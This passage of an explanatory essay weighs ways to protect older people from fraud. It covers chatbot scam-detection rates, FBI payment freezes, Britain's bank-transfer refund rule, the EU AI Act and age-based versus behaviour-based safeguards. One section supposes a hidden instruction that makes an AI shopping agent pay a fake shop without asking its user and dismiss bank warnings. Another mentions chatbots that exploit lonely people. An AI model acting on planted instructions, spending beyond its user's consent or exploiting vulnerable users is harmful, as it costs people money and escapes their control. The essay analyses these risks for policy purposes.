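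Fraud that starts as friendly conversation is the hardest to recognise. Models did well on fake toll and delivery notices, which follow templates, and worst on messages whose sender pretends to have reached a wrong number. Such conversations can lead to the investment scams that cost older people most. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a system that follows a whole conversation. The system wrongly flagged 5 of 76 harmless conversations that began the way scams do (6.6 percent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 15 percent). Two of the five came from the ten wrong-number conversations.

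People who don't use English may get worse protection. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of genuine emails in English but an average of 24.1 percent in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 10.0 to 13.7 percent. Newer models have replaced both and may have closed the gap.

Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* that research on spoken fraud has concentrated almost entirely on English and other languages with plenty of data. They tested seven models on 100 Turkish calls, and the models did better with transcripts than with audio. Uncorrected speech-recognition transcripts worked about as well as ones a native speaker had corrected, which is encouraging for languages that software transcribes well.

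For most people, however, the main problem is probably that they don't ask a chatbot at all. If victims consulted one about one scam in ten and it caught 81 percent of those, it could stop at most 8 percent of all the scams. Catching 93 percent instead would add about one percentage point, while getting people to ask twice as often would add about eight.

### Getting the money back

Some protections act after the payment. The FBI can ask banks to freeze money that a victim has just sent, and HousingWire reports that in 2025 it froze $32.9 million of the $65.4 million at stake in elder fraud cases that went through this process. Older people reported losing $7.75 billion to the FBI that year, so the process reached 0.8 percent of their losses and froze half of that:

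0.0084 × 0.50 ≈ 0.4 percent.

The success rate is high, probably because the process handles cases that people report quickly. Encouraging everyone to report within hours would help more than improving the freeze, although the success rate would surely drop as harder cases came in. Older people also reported losing $540 million to fake recovery services, about 16 times what the FBI froze for them.

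Britain reaches far more victims by making payment firms refund them. Since October 2024, banks and similar firms have had to refund most people tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, usually within five business days and up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, reported that in the first nine months firms resolved 84 percent of claims within five business days.

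Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of these scams was about 21 percent (£73 million a year) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54 to 65 percent.

Newspapers gave a higher figure. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports that victims got back 88 percent of the money lost to scams within the rule's scope. According to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), people made about 269,000 claims, of which 188,000, or 70 percent, were in scope. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.70 × 0.88 ≈ 62 percent, close to Frontier's 65, although the 70 percent is a share of claims and the 88 percent is a share of money.

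The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, or anything that is not a bank transfer, such as cash given to a courier. These gaps could matter a lot to older people. In FBI figures for the United States, complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $4.35 billion of older people's losses, more than half the total. Firms may also refuse to refund a customer who was not careful enough. Refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 percent between firms, partly because firms record cases differently.

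It is harder to say how much fraud the rule prevented, because it applied to every firm at once and Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which had the most reason to improve, but unusually high figures often fall anyway. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, found that this type of fraud rose by 19 percent in 2025. The PSR explains that UK Finance counts claims by the date a firm closes them, whereas Frontier Economics counts scams by the date of the payment. Victims of investment scams may not realise for months that they have lost their money, so the evaluation provides little evidence about long frauds.

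The financial costs and benefits are also close. The £73 million reduction exceeds the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration. If long frauds fell in the same proportion, and if the rule caused the whole rise in scams that send money abroad, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is better, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. Getting their savings back matters to victims either way, although a refund only moves the loss to a bank.

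There is little sign so far that people become careless once they know a bank will refund them. Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule, and FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey for the regulator in which victims who got a refund felt more vigilant afterwards. They may feel more vigilant without being more careful, but few people would choose to go through a fraud to get a refund.

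American regulators have put a similar duty on at least one company. The FTC accused Walmart of processing money transfers that it knew fraudsters had tricked people into sending, many of them older people. Under a settlement, Walmart paid $10 million and must take effective steps against fraud if it offers money transfers. This protects customers who send cash from a shop counter, including those without a smartphone, but only at Walmart.

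### When an agent pays a fraudster

British refund rules assume that a fraudster deceives a person. They cover scams in which somebody manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer into authorising a payment. If an AI agent buys the 78-year-old man's washing machine from a fake shop, the shop has deceived the agent, and the man may never have seen the shop.

His claim could depend on details he can't check. If he said yes to the agent's summary, he arguably authorised the payment. If a hidden instruction made the agent pay without asking him, the payment looks unauthorised, and British rules on refunding unauthorised payments are older and better established. If the agent used a card, the rule on bank transfers would not apply. A bank may also expect him to heed its warnings, but the agent might have received and dismissed them.

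There is a good case for making the agent's company share the loss. It chooses the model, can see attacks on all its users and can block a fake shop for everyone after the first report, none of which the man can do. Britain's equal split gave receiving banks a reason to look for fraudsters' accounts. Splitting a $600 loss three ways, at $200 each, would give the agent's company a reason to look for fake shops. The company could reasonably pay less if the user had ignored a clear warning in a form he could understand, which for a poor reader means a spoken one.

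### What a ban on exploitation can reach

The European Union's AI Act bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Such a ban could address harms that refunds don't, such as a companion chatbot that exploits an old man's loneliness to keep him talking. It applies to the company, so the user doesn't have to notice anything, turn on a setting or read a warning.

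The prohibition will do little about ordinary fraud, because people who run scam compounds already break the law and another ban won't deter them. Poor reading is not on the list, although many people who read badly are also poor or disabled. It can also be hard to tell exploitation from good service. A product that lonely people use for hours may be comforting them, taking advantage of them, or both, and a regulator couldn't tell which from usage figures alone.

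### Age, behaviour or advance choice

Protecting people because they are old can be demeaning. A woman of 72 who has run a business may resent a bank that holds up her payments while her son's go straight through. She has a right to spend her money, even unwisely. A delay can also harm her if she needs to pay a deposit that afternoon.

Age is a poor way to find fraud. People over 60 make up about 30 percent of American adults and account for 42 percent of reported losses, so a rule that covers only them misses more than half of those losses. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments to new recipients, 100 of them fraudulent, and people over 60 make 30 percent of all the payments and 42 percent of the fraudulent ones. If the bank checked every payment by someone over 60, it would check 30,000 payments to find 42 frauds.

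- holding every payment by customers over 60: 30,000 holds for 42 frauds, or about 710 holds per fraud
- holding the 5 percent of payments that look most unusual, if they include 60 of the frauds: 5,000 holds, or about 80 per fraud

The 60 is invented, but the second rule would beat the first as long as it caught more than 7 frauds.

| What triggers the protection | Whom it restricts | Main weakness |
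|---|---|---|
| Age | Everyone over the limit | Misses younger victims and insults competent customers |
| Behaviour, such as a large payment to a new recipient | Anyone who does it, for a short time | Offenders can coach victims to split payments or lie to the bank |
| The user's own advance choice | Only people who asked for it | Few may sign up, and the careful may sign up first |

A rule based on behaviour can treat all customers alike and still help older people most. A few very large losses make up most of the money that older Americans report losing, so a check on unusually large payment totals would apply to most of that money. The bank would have to add up payments over several weeks, because victims of investment scams often pay in stages.

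Letting people choose protections in advance respects their wishes best, but like any opt-in tool, it reaches only those who seek it out unless somebody asks them. A bank could ask every customer who opens an account, aloud where necessary, whether large payments to new people should wait a day and whether the bank should ring anyone first. A relative the bank rings should be able to question a payment but not make one, because relatives sometimes steal too.

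British refund rules avoid the objection in another way, by treating someone as vulnerable if personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, whatever their age. If that vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves, the bank can't refuse a refund for carelessness or deduct up to £100 from it. This gives people more protection without restricting what they do with their money, although they may have to tell the bank about a bereavement or a failing memory to get it.

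The hardest cases involve people who don't want protection. DeLiema told Think Global Health, an online publication, that it is nearly impossible to get victims to break off a relationship with a scammer. One romance scam victim knew that the chatbot sending morning messages felt no love, but valued the messages because the victim's children rarely called. Delaying a payment by a day would probably not change that person's mind, and treating them as incapable would be wrong if they understand what they are doing. The bank can still refuse to send money to an account it knows belongs to a fraudster. That decision is based on the account, so it would apply equally to a 30-year-old customer.
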